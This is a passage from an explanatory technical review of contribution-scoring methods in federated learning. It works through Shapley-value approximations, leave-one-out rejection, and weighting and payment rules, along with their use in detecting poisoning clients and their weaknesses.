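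With ten clients and a budget of 32, IPSS covers the empty coalition, the ten single clients and about 20 of the 45 pairs. The clients train these models from scratch, but this is fairly quick because each model uses the data of only one or two clients.

The next table compares the methods on handwritten characters from ten groups of writers. Wei and colleagues measured the errors against the exact values obtained by retraining.

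| Method | Simple network: minutes | Relative error | Convolutional network: minutes | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, by retraining | 1,600 | 0 | 669 | 0 |
| Random orders with early stopping | 51 | 0.82 | 20 | 0.83 |
| Group testing | 69 | 0.85 | 27 | 0.87 |
| Coalition against everyone outside it | 100 | 1.16 | 43 | 2.60 |
| One-round recombination | 24 | 3.09 | 11 | 0.76 |
| Multi-round recombination | 63 | 0.83 | 42 | 0.71 |
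| GTG-Shapley | 18 | 0.85 | 11 | 0.75 |
| IPSS | 9 | 0.02 | 4 | 0.02 |

IPSS was the fastest and by far the most accurate. Its lead in accuracy was smaller on census records, where the method that compares each coalition with all the clients outside it had an error of 0.09, against 0.08 for IPSS, but took nine times as long. With six clients and a budget of eight coalitions, IPSS's error on handwriting rose to 0.49 for the simple network.

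The figures for GTG-Shapley are hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' results. They reported an absolute error of less than 0.01 in most settings, which would be a relative error of a few percent if the clients shared an accuracy gain of about 0.9. The data and the implementations differed, and either difference could explain the gap. Relative error also penalizes scores that are in the right proportions but on the wrong scale. For example, halving every correct score gives a relative error of 0.5 without changing the ranking or any client's share of a payment.

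A more serious concern is that IPSS tends to undervalue clients with rare data, who are often the ones a federation most wants to keep. In the five-client example, if IPSS uses every coalition of up to two clients, A and B each score 3.5, C scores 2.4 and each attacker scores −1.4. C should have the highest score, but it falls behind A and B because IPSS leaves out what C adds to larger coalitions. C's data are unique, so it adds 6 points however many clients have already joined, while A's data are worth less as coalitions grow because B is more likely to be present.

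The theoretical support for IPSS does not cover this case. Wei and colleagues prove that the error is small for linear regression when every client has the same amount of data from the same distribution. But all clients then have the same expected Shapley value, so splitting the total equally among them would work just as well.

They also ran a test with up to 100 clients, which is too many to calculate exact values. Some clients had no data and others had copies of each other's data, so the correct scores were zero for the first group and equal within the second. IPSS had the smallest errors, and its running time rose only 2.4-fold between 20 and 100 clients. However, the budget at that size covers only single clients and a small share of the pairs, and a score based only on how well each client does alone would also pass this test. When Chen and colleagues tried such a score with eight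 clients, it worked almost as well as the Shapley value if clients differed mainly in how much data they had, but only moderately well if they had different mixes of labels.

### Scoring groups of clients

*Rewarding the Heroes* reduces the number of players instead. Its method, hierarchical gradient-based Shapley, first scores groups of similar clients and then divides each group's score among its members. "Heroes" are clients with rare and valuable data. In each round, the server works as follows:

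1. It multiplies each update by a fixed random matrix, which shortens it from millions of numbers to 1,024 or 2,048. This roughly preserves the distances between updates.
2. It sorts the clients into about $\sqrt{N}$ groups with similar shortened updates, where $N$ is the number of clients.
3. It estimates each group's Shapley value from 50 random joining orders, using recombination and the fall in validation loss.
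4. It compares each client's gradient with the gradient on the validation set. Clients whose gradients do not point in a helpful direction get zero. The others divide the group's score according to an exponential function of how well they match.

This takes 10 groups and 500 evaluations per round with 100 clients, and 31 groups and 1,550 evaluations with 1,000 clients. Shortening the updates lets the server form the groups faster. It cut the time to score 100 clients from 426 seconds per round to 14 and barely changed the ranking.

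Only the third step calculates Shapley values. In the five-client example, A and B would form one group, C another, and D and E a third. These groups would score 10, 6 and −4. The method never gives a client a negative score, so D and E would get zero, and it would scale down the other scores to keep the total at 12. A and B would get 3.75 each and C would get 4.5. The ranking is right, but the attack lowers the useful clients' scores.

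The division within groups can also be very unequal. At the chosen setting, a client whose match with the validation gradient is 0.25 higher than another's gets a share 148 times as large. If two clients have similar data and differ only in that one sends a slightly larger update, their Shapley values would be much closer.

The paper's strongest test used 16 clients and small colour photographs, because exact values could still be computed in that setting. The method's ranking had a correlation of 0.985 with the exact one, and scoring took half a second per round, compared with more than five hours for the exact calculation. GTG-Shapley reached a correlation of 0.81 in 12 seconds. This comparison may not be fair, because the paper describes GTG-Shapley as relying on similarities between pairs of clients, which is not how Liu and colleagues' algorithm works.

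For larger federations, the benchmark was permutation sampling with 10,000 orders. On chest X-rays split among 100 simulated hospitals, the new method took 14 seconds, compared with more than five hours for the benchmark. The paper reports a correlation of 0.965 for the new method and 0.990 for the benchmark, but it is unclear what the reference ranking was, because nobody can calculate exact values for 100 clients.

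The guarantee for the 50 orders is also weak. It allows an error of 0.05 in each group's score, assuming that the utilities of any two coalitions differ by at most 0.1 in a round. Under that assumption, the average score across 31 groups is at most about 0.003, so the permitted error is more than 15 times the average. The good rankings in the experiments are better evidence than this bound.

The method also needs clients who differ enough to form meaningful groups. When the clients' data were IID, the correlation fell to 0.45. The true scores are then nearly equal and their order is largely noise, so the lower correlation is less of a problem for detection than for payment, where the exponential division could still turn small score differences between equally useful clients into large differences in pay.

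## Using scores to find attackers and bad data

To exclude bad clients, a server needs a rule for identifying them from their scores. It can exclude a fixed number of the lowest-scoring clients, exclude every client below a threshold, or group clients with similar scores and exclude the lowest group.

Suppose five clients score 3.1, 3.0, 2.8, 0.4 and −0.5. The client with −0.5 is an attacker, and the one with 0.4 is honest but has unusual data.

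| Rule | Clients it excludes | If nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the lowest-ranked client | The attacker | Excludes one honest client |
| Exclude the two lowest-ranked clients | The attacker and the client with unusual data | Excludes two honest clients |
| Exclude scores below zero | The attacker | Excludes nobody, unless noise pushes an honest client's score below zero |
| Split the clients into two groups | The attacker and the client with unusual data | Excludes the lower group |

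The usual way to split clients is to minimise the sum of squared distances between each score and its group's average. Grouping 0.4 with −0.5 gives a sum of 0.45, while leaving the attacker on its own gives 5.0, so the honest client is grouped with the attacker.

A cut-off of zero works best in this example, but scores are noisy, and some attacks barely change a client's score. Ranking and two-group splitting always flag at least one client, even when there are no attackers or bad data.

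### Leave-one-out rejection

Researchers working on spam filters proposed the earliest version of this idea in 2008, before federated learning existed. Their method, Reject On Negative Impact, trains a filter with and without a given email and discards the email if it makes the filter worse at classifying other messages.

A federated version from 2020, loss function-based rejection, applies the same test to clients. In each round, the server combines the updates with and without each client's, and measures the loss of both models on a validation set. It then drops the updates that raise the loss most. Someone has to decide in advance how many to drop.

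Attackers who duplicate each other's damage can escape this test, as D and E did in the earlier five-client example, but this doesn't work for every kind of attack. Suppose a model has one parameter, and utility is how far the parameter moves in the right direction. Four honest clients each send an update of +1, and a sign-flipping client with the same amount of data sends −1. The average is 0.6, and it would be 1 without the sign-flipper, so the sign-flipper's leave-one-out score is −0.4. Each honest client's score is 0.1. If one of the honest clients also starts flipping signs, the two attackers score −0.3 each and the remaining honest clients 0.2 each. Both attackers still have negative scores because each adds to the damage done by the other.

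The gap is wider with the Shapley value, which gives a single sign-flipping attacker −0.71 and each honest client 0.33. Exact scores should therefore make such a crude attack easy to spot.

### Ranking clients by their federated Shapley value

Wang and colleagues tested both federated scores on 100 simulated clients, with ten taking part in each round. In the handwritten-digit tests, each client had 600 images. For the non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit before dividing them up, so most clients had images of only about two digits.

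Twenty clients were given wrong labels for only 10% of their digits, or 3% of their images in a test with small colour photographs. This is harder than the common test, in which a bad client's labels are entirely random. All the clients were then ranked to see how many of the 20 would be found by inspecting the lowest-ranked first.

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value did about equally well with IID data, but the Shapley value did better with non-IID data. Wang and colleagues suspect that the clients' models overfit their own data and drift apart, which makes it harder to spot a noisy client by comparing it only with all the others together.

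In the backdoor test, 30% of clients were malicious. The trigger was a striped wall in the background of the photographs and a pattern of pixels in the digits. The Shapley value revealed the attackers sooner than leave-one-out did in both published comparisons. With non-IID data, some honest clients also had low scores, but normalising the scores in each round, as described earlier, helped considerably.

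These results show that the ranking contains useful information, but they don't provide a cutoff for treating a client as bad. Wang and colleagues plot how many bad clients are found as the inspection continues, and a server would still have to decide when to stop. A rough ranking might be enough if the server could check the suspects' data directly, but federated learning normally prevents this.

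Partial participation is another problem. The digit model trained for 25 rounds, and the average client took part in only 2.5 of them. The chance that the server never picked a given client is $0.9^{25}$, or about 7%, so about seven of the 100 clients would score exactly zero whatever their data. They would rank above every client with a negative score.

### Splitting clients into two groups

*FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025) proposes a defence that uses Shapley values to decide whose updates to include in the shared model. It does not require knowing the number of attackers. Other papers often use "FedSV" to abbreviate the federated Shapley value of Wang and colleagues, which is a different method.

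In each round, the server estimates every client's Shapley value from random joining orders and their reverses. It combines the result with the client's scores from earlier rounds, so that one unusual round counts for less. It then compares two descriptions of the scores. If $D_1$ is the sum of squared distances from the average of all the scores, and $D_2$ is the smallest sum it can get by splitting the clients into two groups, it makes the split when

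$$D_2 + \lambda \le D_1.$$

The number $\lambda$ is a penalty for splitting the clients into two groups. If the server splits them, it averages only the updates from the higher-scoring group. Otherwise, it averages the updates from all clients. An excluded client can return in a later round if its score improves.

The tests used 20 clients, each with images of only three digits. In most tests, between 4 and 10 of the clients were malicious. Otmani and colleagues ran each test 20 times, for 100 rounds each time. They counted a defence as successful if the model reached at least 80% of the accuracy it would have had without an attack. FedSV succeeded in every run, including those with half of the clients malicious.

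FedSV was compared mainly with Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to their neighbours. Multi-Krum did about as well as FedSV against 40% attackers when it was given the number of attackers, but failed at 50%. This is to be expected, because Multi-Krum only compares clients with each other and so relies on most of them being honest. FedSV compares them with labelled data, which remain a valid test of a model even when honest clients are in the minority.

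The evidence has gaps, though. Otmani and colleagues show results only for sign flipping, although they report similar results for random noise and backdoors. They describe the attack as reversing the sign of the model's parameters, which is more drastic than reversing an update and should be easy to detect. They also appear to have calculated the scores on the same test images they used to judge the final model, which gives the filter an advantage it would not have in practice.

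More importantly, Otmani and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero. With this setting, the filter splits the clients in every round, even if all of them are honest, because two groups always fit the scores at least as well as one. If the scores of honest clients follow a normal distribution, the best split puts about half of them in the lower group. Otmani and colleagues report neither a test without attackers nor the number of honest clients the filter excluded.

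A positive penalty $\lambda$ could fix this, but the paper defines it inconsistently, as a fixed amount in one formula and a share of $D_1$ in another. Splitting a large set of normally distributed scores reduces the sum of squares by about 64% ($2/\pi$) even when there are no real groups, so if $\lambda$ is a share, it would have to exceed 0.64 to keep such clients together. The printed algorithm also selects the split with the largest sum of squares, presumably a misprint for the smallest.

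### A test in which the Shapley score missed the attacker

Pejo and colleagues got a much less encouraging result with five clients and small colour photographs. The clients had IID data, and one of them flipped its labels or reversed its gradients. In a separate test, the share of random labels varied across the five clients from none to all. The researchers repeated each test ten times.

They compared GTG-Shapley, which they based on loss, with a cosine score. A cosine score depends on the angle between a client's update and the combined update, and can be computed without removing any clients. The cosine is 1 if the updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Their version averages the cosine over rounds and gives higher scores to clients whose updates agree with the combined one. They rescaled both kinds of score so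 that the five clients' scores add up to 1.

| Test | Score | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 5 flips labels | GTG-Shapley | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.222 | 0.192 |
| | Cosine | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Random labels: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | GTG-Shapley | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.189 |
| | Cosine | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.193 | 0.173 |

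GTG-Shapley gave the label-flipper a score of 0.192. The honest clients averaged 0.202, but one of them scored 0.191, lower than the label-flipper. In the label-noise test, GTG-Shapley gave the highest score to the client with 75% random labels. The cosine score ranked the label-flipper last and put the noisy clients in the right order.

The gap of 0.01 is also small compared with the variation between runs. Most clients' GTG-Shapley scores had a spread of about 0.04. If the scores of the attacker and one honest client vary independently, the standard error of their average difference after $n$ runs is $0.04\sqrt{2/n}$. For the gap to equal two standard errors,

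$$2 \times 0.04\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 0.01, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = 2\left(\frac{0.08}{0.01}\right)^2 = 128.$$

Comparing the attacker with the average of all four honest clients would take fewer runs, about 80 to 100, depending on whether one accounts for the scores having to add up to 1. But a real federation usually trains its model only once. If the scores are normally distributed, the attacker would score below a given honest client in about 57% of single runs, compared with 50% by chance.

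Reversed gradients were only slightly easier to detect. The attacker scored 0.184 under GTG-Shapley, and the honest clients averaged about 0.204. The cosine score again separated them much more clearly, with 0.145 for the attacker and 0.214 for each honest client.

This is surprising, because the one-parameter example suggests that a client who reverses its updates should have a Shapley value far below everyone else's. Otmani and colleagues also saw a clear gap. The problem may therefore be the approximation rather than the Shapley value itself. Pejo and colleagues describe GTG-Shapley as skipping any round in which the loss does not fall by at least a small amount, and as counting a client's contribution only if it exceeds a small threshold. If their code also drops negative contributions, it discards the evidence that would expose an attacker.

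Rescaling keeps the clients in the same order within a run but removes the natural zero point, so readers can't tell from the published scores whether a threshold of zero would have worked.

Finding the attacker with the cosine score was easier here than it would be in many real federations, because the data was IID and four of the five clients were honest. The honest updates were similar and dominated the combined update, so the attacker's stood out. If most clients colluded, or an honest client had unusual data, the score could flag the wrong client.

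The cosine score also depends on how the server combines the updates. Pejo and colleagues repeated the label-noise test with Krum, which uses a single client's update that is close to its neighbours instead of the average. The clients with 75% and 100% random labels then got the two highest cosine scores. The researchers suspect that it was hard to pick a good update with Krum when nearly every client had some bad labels.

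Robust methods of combining updates can also make GTG-Shapley scores misleading. With Zeno, which keeps the updates that most reduce the loss on trusted data, the label-flipper had the highest average GTG-Shapley score of the five clients, at 0.210. Pejo and colleagues argue that a robust method can limit an attacker's influence so well that the attacker no longer appears harmful.

### Watching for a change in behaviour

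Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the round-by-round scores from FLContrib can reveal a client that starts to attack partway through training.

In the simplest test, one of four clients flipped its labels with probability 0.5 during one period of training. A standard statistical method for finding sudden changes in a series estimated the probability of a change at each point. This probability averaged 0.91 over the attack period. The average rose to 0.97 when the client flipped labels with probability 0.7, and fell to 0.82 when two of eight clients attacked.

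These are good results, but the clients otherwise had uniform data. In practice, an honest client's score could also change suddenly, for instance if a hospital buys a new scanner. The method detects a change, but someone still has to find out what caused it.

Ghosh and colleagues also grouped clients by the shape of their score histories. They measured success as the fraction of honest clients among all clients in groups that contained at least one honest client. A value of 1 means no attacker shared a group with an honest client.

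This measure can be high even when the method fails completely. If all four clients end up in one group and one of them is an attacker, the result is 3/4, or 0.75. With one attacker among eight clients, it is 0.875. Ghosh and colleagues report that separation improves as they add honest clients and gets worse as they add attackers, but the measure would show both trends even if the method did not separate attackers from honest clients at all.

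### Why accuracy can miss a backdoor

A label-flipping client worsens the model's predictions on ordinary examples, so it lowers validation accuracy at least slightly. A successful backdoor leaves those predictions intact, so it hardly affects any coalition's utility unless the validation set contains the trigger.

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how small the effect on accuracy can be. It reports a related attack in which 20 of 100 clients taught the model to misclassify certain unusual images that needed no added trigger. The attack worked on 17.4% of these images, and the model's ordinary accuracy was 81.9%. Removing 18 of the attackers and retraining the model reduced the attack's success rate to 5.6% and raised ordinary accuracy to 82.8%.

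That is a gain of 0.9 percentage points for 18 clients, or about 0.05 points each. On a validation set of 1,000 images, each image accounts for 0.1 points, so the average attacker reduced the number of correct answers by less than one. Loss would pick up smaller differences than accuracy, but it still wouldn't measure the backdoor itself.

Wang and colleagues found backdoors with a score based on ordinary performance. Their attackers put 20 backdoor images in every batch of 64, so nearly a third of the images they trained on did not help with the main task. The score probably detected this loss of useful training. An attacker who used fewer backdoor images, or who had more good data than the other clients, might well have avoided suspicion.

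The server could solve the problem by adding examples of the attack to the validation set, but it would have to know the trigger, and a consortium would want to detect backdoors that nobody has discovered yet.

### Honest clients with rare data

Scores can also make an honest client look like an attacker because its data are unusual. If a client has only images of eights and nines, local training can push its model towards predicting "eight" or "nine" for every image. Tested alone, its update will then look harmful on a validation set with all ten digits, although the shared model may need it to recognise eights and nines.

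The Shapley value is vulnerable to this because it includes small coalitions. Suppose three ordinary clients have similar data, and any one of them improves the model by 10 points in a round, but adding the other two improves it no further. The table shows the effect of adding a fourth client with rare data.

| Ordinary clients already present | Utility before | Utility after | Marginal contribution |
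|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 2 |

The client improves the full model by 2 points, so its leave-one-out score is 2. Its Shapley value is the average of the four contributions, −1.25. A server that excluded every client with a negative Shapley value would therefore make its model worse. Leave-one-out is more relevant here because it measures whether the shared model is better with the client or without it.

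Neither score is reliable in every case. Leave-one-out, for example, can miss attackers who duplicate each other. The server could investigate clients with low Shapley values and exclude them only if removing the whole group improves the model. It could also check the model's accuracy on each class.

Methods that only compare clients' updates can make the same mistake. In tests by Otmani and colleagues, Multi-Krum did worse against 20% malicious clients than against 40% when it was not given the number of attackers. The attackers in the 20% case happened to hold half of the images of zeros, ones and twos. The honest clients with the rest of those images sent updates unlike any other client's, so Multi-Krum never selected them, and the model did not learn those digits properly.

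### Tracing attackers after a failure

Jia and colleagues propose FLForensics, which starts only after someone has found an input that triggers the attack, so it doesn't have to search for an unknown backdoor. The server can then look for the clients that caused this particular mistake, rather than those that made the model less accurate in general.

During training, the server stores the shared model and every client's update at regular intervals. When someone later finds an input $x$ that the model misclassifies with the attacker's label $y$, the server calculates an influence score for each client:

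$$s_i = -\sum_t \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t) \cdot \Delta_{i,t}.$$

The sum covers the stored rounds in which client $i$ took part. The client's update is $\Delta_{i,t}$, the server's step size is $\alpha_t$, and $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the loss for giving $x$ the label $y$. This gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so an update that points the other way makes the wrong answer more likely and gets a positive score. For example, in a model with one parameter, a gradient of 2, a step size of 1 and an update of −0.5 give the client a score of 1.

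An honest client can also get a high score. For example, if the attacker's label is "cat", an honest client with many photographs of cats also pushes the model towards predicting "cat". Jia and colleagues therefore calculate another score, $s'_i$, using the same label but an input unrelated to the attack, such as an image of random pixels.

| Client | Score on the misclassified input | Score on the unrelated input |
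|---|---|---|
| Attacker | High | Low |
| Honest, with many examples of the attacker's label | High | High |
| Honest, with few such examples | Low | Low |

The server groups clients with similar pairs of scores, using a method that does not require the number of groups in advance. It treats groups with a positive average $s_i$ as suspects. For each suspect group, it divides the average $s'_i$ by the average $s_i$, and flags the group if the result is no higher than the same ratio for all the suspects together.

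Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on four image datasets and one set of tweets, with three kinds of attack on each. A fifth of the clients were malicious. The method wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of the honest clients and missed at most 12.5% of the attackers. Without the extra score from the unrelated input, it wrongly flagged between 10% and 16% of the honest clients in 13 of the 15 tests.

FLForensics has a weakness much like that of FedSV without a penalty. The ratio for all the suspects is a weighted average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group's ratio must be at or below it. If any group has a positive average score, the server always accuses someone. In one test, where the trigger was only two pixels wide and the attack almost never worked, FLForensics missed every attacker and accused 12.5% of the honest clients.

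Jia and colleagues point out that such an attack does no harm, and that attackers who try to evade the method generally make their attacks less effective. But when each attacker poisoned its update with probability 0.2 in each round, the attack still worked on 20% of the target images, and FLForensics missed 35% of the attackers.

They also prove that attackers get higher influence scores than honest clients that have few examples of the target label. But the proof assumes that, in every stored round, an attacker's update makes the wrong answer at least as likely as an honest client's update does. The conclusion follows almost directly from this assumption, so the experiments are better evidence.

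The method's main drawback is how much storage it needs. Keeping 150 rounds of updates from 100 clients took about 15 gigabytes for a small image model, and larger models need more. The server must also be able to see each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents. Finally, the method can help only after an attack has reached a model in use, so it can supplement a defence during training but not replace it.

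### Detecting attackers without removing anyone

In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose SafeFL, which detects malicious clients by testing each client's own model on a small set of artificial examples. It needs neither coalitions nor real validation data.

In each of the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server groups the clients' models by similarity, averages the largest group and saves the resulting shared model. It then creates 100 artificial examples, adjusting them until training on them moves one saved model close to a later one. The examples need to have a similar effect on training to real data, but they do not have to look like it.

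From then on, the server measures the loss of every client's model on these examples. In the better of two versions, it groups the models by loss and uses only the largest group. It excludes the other clients for that round only, so wrongly excluding a client does less damage than it would if exclusion were permanent.

SafeFL takes one evaluation per client in each round, so 100 clients need 100 evaluations, while even leave-one-out needs 101. But SafeFL measures how well each client's model performs on its own, not what the client adds to the others, so it does not solve the problem of rare data. It also assumes that the largest group is honest, which enough colluding attackers could exploit.

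Dou and colleagues tested it with 100 to 400 clients, 30% of whom were malicious. The better version classified between 94% and 100% of clients correctly in the main tests, and neither kind of error exceeded 10%. (The two columns of error rates in the published table seem to be swapped, because its accuracy figures add up only if one exchanges them.)

The experiments also tested every detector with no attackers present, which many papers don't do. SafeFL's better version flagged at most 2% of the honest clients as attackers. FLAME, an older method that groups clients by their updates, flagged between 35% and 44%. A server that used FLAME as a precaution could lose more than a third of its honest updates for no benefit if there were no attackers.

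The results for SafeFL's other version are harder to believe. It accepts clients whose loss is no higher than the median, so it should reject about half of them in every round. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, it would reject at least 20 honest ones and could classify at most 80% correctly. The paper reports 87% to 100%, which does not fit the rule as described and is a reason for some caution about the other figures.

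When attackers are rare, even a good detector will flag more honest clients than attackers. Suppose it catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 10% of honest clients. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, it flags 27 attackers and 7 honest clients. With five attackers, it flags four or five of them and nine or ten honest clients, so about two-thirds of the flagged clients are honest. Most experiments use far more attackers than a consortium of known companies would expect to have.

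A milder response is to give suspected clients less weight instead of excluding them. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, B and V P, 2026) does this using only the training loss each client reports. If a client's loss suddenly jumps, or stays high and hardly changes, the server reduces that client's weight for a few rounds, then restores it if nothing else suspicious happens.

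The evidence for this method is thin. Bhaskar and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits with five clients, one of which reported false losses. The final model was 84% accurate, compared with 41% for FedAvg. But FedAvg doesn't use the reported losses, so false reports alone could not have harmed its model. Either the attacker also did something the paper doesn't describe, or the two runs differed in some other way. An attacker could also evade the method by sending a harmful update with a plausible loss.

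## Turning scores into weights and payments

A server can weight clients' updates by contribution score instead of data size. The simplest rule sets negative scores to zero and divides each remaining score by their total. In the five-client example, the Shapley scores of 5, 5, 6, −2 and −2 become weights of 31%, 31%, 38%, 0% and 0%. A client with a low positive score keeps a little influence, so the server doesn't have to decide whether the client is an attacker.

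The same arithmetic can divide money, though payments need more accurate scores.

### How FedTSV calculates weights

FedTSV, the weighting method that Kuznetsov and Wang propose, compares clients' updates with one that the server makes itself. In each round, the server takes these steps:

1. It trains a copy of the shared model on its validation data, for as many steps as the clients train on theirs. The resulting change in the parameters is the reference update, $\Delta_{\text{val}}$.
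2. For any coalition $S$ of the clients present, it takes the plain average of their updates, $\Delta_S$, and calculates the utility
$$v_t(S) = \left(1 + \frac{\|\Delta_S - \Delta_{\text{val}}\|^2}{\|\Delta_{\text{val}}\|^2}\right)^{-1}.$$
3. It estimates each client's Shapley value under this utility from random joining orders. This is the client's trajectory Shapley value for the round.
4. It adds the value to the client's running total. An absent client's total stays the same.
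5. It sets negative totals to zero and weights this round's updates in proportion to the totals. If every client present has a weight of zero, it weights them all equally.

The utility is 1 when a coalition's update matches the reference, and it approaches 0 as the two move apart. The empty coalition, whose update is zero, gets 0.5. The clients' scores in any round therefore add up to at most 0.5. This prevents a big early improvement from outweighing the rest of training, which can happen when utility is the fall in loss.

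Suppose the model has one parameter and the reference update is 1. Clients A and B also send 1, but client C flips the sign of its update and sends −1. A alone has a utility of 1, C alone has 0.2, and all three together have 0.69. The Shapley values are 0.28 for A and B and −0.37 for C. If this is the first round, A and B get half the weight each and C gets none, so the parameter moves by 1. With equal weights, it would move by only 1/3.

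The running total stops one unusual round from changing the weights much, but it also makes the weights slow to respond. If C had been honest for ten rounds before attacking, it would have earned about 0.17 per round. It would then have 25% of the weight in its first attack and keep some weight for four rounds. After 100 honest rounds, it would keep some weight for 45 rounds. An honest newcomer that joins A and B after ten rounds, however, starts with only 3% of the weight, although its updates are as good as theirs.

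The utility also penalizes unusual data. A client's update, taken alone, scores better than no update only if it is closer to the reference than a zero update is. If the update is as long as the reference, the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees. An honest client with only a few kinds of example could easily exceed that angle.

### The test with corrupted labels

Kuznetsov and Wang tested FedTSV on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients and 500 rounds. In one setting, 50 clients had IID data, 30 had non-IID data and 20 were malicious clients with corrupted labels. The other setting had 25, 25 and 50 of these clients, respectively. The server held 500 validation images and used 20 joining orders per round. They compared FedTSV with methods including leave-one-out weights and the cosine-gradient Shapley value, an earlier score that needs no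 validation data.

| Method | Accuracy with 20% malicious | Accuracy with 50% malicious | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedTSV | Highest | Highest, moderately lower than with 20% | Zero for all malicious clients and many honest non-IID ones |
| Leave-one-out | Kept improving, but ended lower | Kept improving, but ended lower | Substantial for most honest clients, small but mostly positive for malicious ones |
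| FedAvg | Kept improving, but ended lower | Little progress after the early rounds | Equal for all |
| Cosine-gradient Shapley | Unstable, and fell near the end | Little progress after the early rounds | Near zero for many honest clients, highest for a malicious one |

Kuznetsov and Wang show the accuracies only as curves, so the size of FedTSV's lead is hard to judge.

FedTSV excluded every malicious client when they made up half the federation, which is a strong result. But it also gave zero weight to many honest clients with non-IID data, while leave-one-out kept most of them. Overall accuracy may not show the effect on those clients. FedAvg and the cosine-gradient score don't use the 500 labelled images, which could explain part of the difference. A useful extra baseline would have been FedAvg with the server's own reference update added to the average.

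Score-based weights may matter much less when no client attacks. *Rewarding the Heroes* compares FedAvg with its own Shapley-based method on chest X-rays, using AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Without an attack, both methods reached 0.85. When 30% of the clients swapped diagnoses, FedAvg fell to 0.55 and the Shapley-based method fell to 0.84.

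### Earlier and alternative weighting schemes

*Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the cosine-gradient Shapley value. The server first scales all updates to the same length. A coalition's utility is the cosine of the angle between its combined update and that of all clients.

Calculating exact Shapley values for this utility would still require every coalition, so they replace each one with the client's own cosine score, $\psi_{i,t}$. The client's weight is a moving average,

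$$r_{i,t} = \alpha\, r_{i,t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\psi_{i,t},$$

which the server rescales so that all the weights add up to 1, and then uses in the next round. Unlike FedTSV's running total, a moving average gradually forgets old rounds.

In a test on random vectors, the shortcut came closer to the exact values than sampling did. This is weak evidence that it would do so in real training, because random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, while honest clients' updates tend to point in similar directions.

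ShapFed, a later method from *Redefining Contributions*, scores clients separately for each class. The paper reports that weighting by these scores beats FedAvg, especially when some classes are much rarer than others. Per-class scores could help a client whose data matter for only one or two classes.

Other methods use measures besides Shapley values to weight clients. *CoRe-Fed* (2026) adjusts a client's weight based on how often the client has taken part and how well its model's internal representations of the data match the shared model's. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious or Benign?*, combine cosine scores with Shapley values to tell attackers from honest clients with unusual data. They then correct the malicious updates with a geometric projection instead of discarding them.

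### How weights affect the next scores

Once scores set the weights, they also affect the model used to compute the next scores. With cosine scores, this feedback can exclude an honest minority of clients.

Suppose clients A and B always send updates in one direction, and C sends an equally long update at right angles to theirs. All three start with equal weights, and each new set of weights is proportional to the latest cosine scores. The combined update points mostly in A and B's direction, so C's cosine is half of theirs, and its weight falls from 33% to 20%. Each later combined update is even closer to A and B's direction, so C's weight falls to 11%, then 6%, and eventually almost to zero, even though its data and updates never changed. A moving average would slow this down, but C's weight would still approach zero.

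Validation data provide a fixed point of comparison. If the only client with images of ships loses weight, the model gets worse at recognising ships. The reference update should then point more towards improving ship recognition, and this would raise the client's next scores. This works only if the validation set contains ships. FedTSV also gives coalition members equal weight when it scores them, whatever their weights in the shared model, so a client with zero weight can regain weight.

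Changing weights also make it harder to prove that training converges. Standard proofs for FedAvg assume that the server is minimising a fixed weighted average of the clients' losses. If the weights change every round, so does the quantity being minimised. Kuznetsov and Wang acknowledge that the usual proofs do not directly apply to FedTSV and leave a convergence proof to future work. Even if training converges, the resulting model may differ from the one that fixed weights would give.

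Xu and colleagues prove that clients who send better updates end up with models whose training loss is closer to that of the server's model. This is a result about fairness, and it does not guarantee that the server's model is good.

### Dividing $10,000

Suppose the five clients in the earlier example have $10,000 to divide. The table compares paying them in exact proportion to their Shapley scores, which would fine the attackers, with three rules that fine nobody.

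| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley score | 5 | 5 | 6 | −2 | −2 |
| Pay in proportion and fine the attackers | $4,167 | $4,167 | $5,000 | −$1,667 | −$1,667 |
| Set negative scores to zero | $3,125 | $3,125 | $3,750 | $0 | $0 |
| Subtract the lowest score from every score | $3,182 | $3,182 | $3,636 | $0 | $0 |
| Subtract the lowest score, then square | $3,025 | $3,025 | $3,951 | $0 | $0 |

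The last three rules give similar payments here, but subtracting the lowest score always pays the lowest-scoring client nothing, even if every client is useful. If D and E leave, A, B and C have scores of 5, 5 and 6. Setting negative scores to zero still pays them $3,125, $3,125 and $3,750, while subtracting the lowest score pays A and B nothing and gives C the whole $10,000.

It can also reward an attacker when another client scores much lower. If E's score were −20 and the other scores stayed the same, D would receive $1,915 even though it makes the model worse.

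Setting negative scores to zero is safer, but the effect depends on when the server does it. Suppose a free-rider's true score is zero and its measured score in each round has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the server sets negative scores to zero every round, the free-rider earns about 0.4 points per round on average, or 40 points over 100 rounds. If the server instead adds up the scores from all 100 rounds and then sets a negative total to zero, the free-rider earns about 4 points on average.

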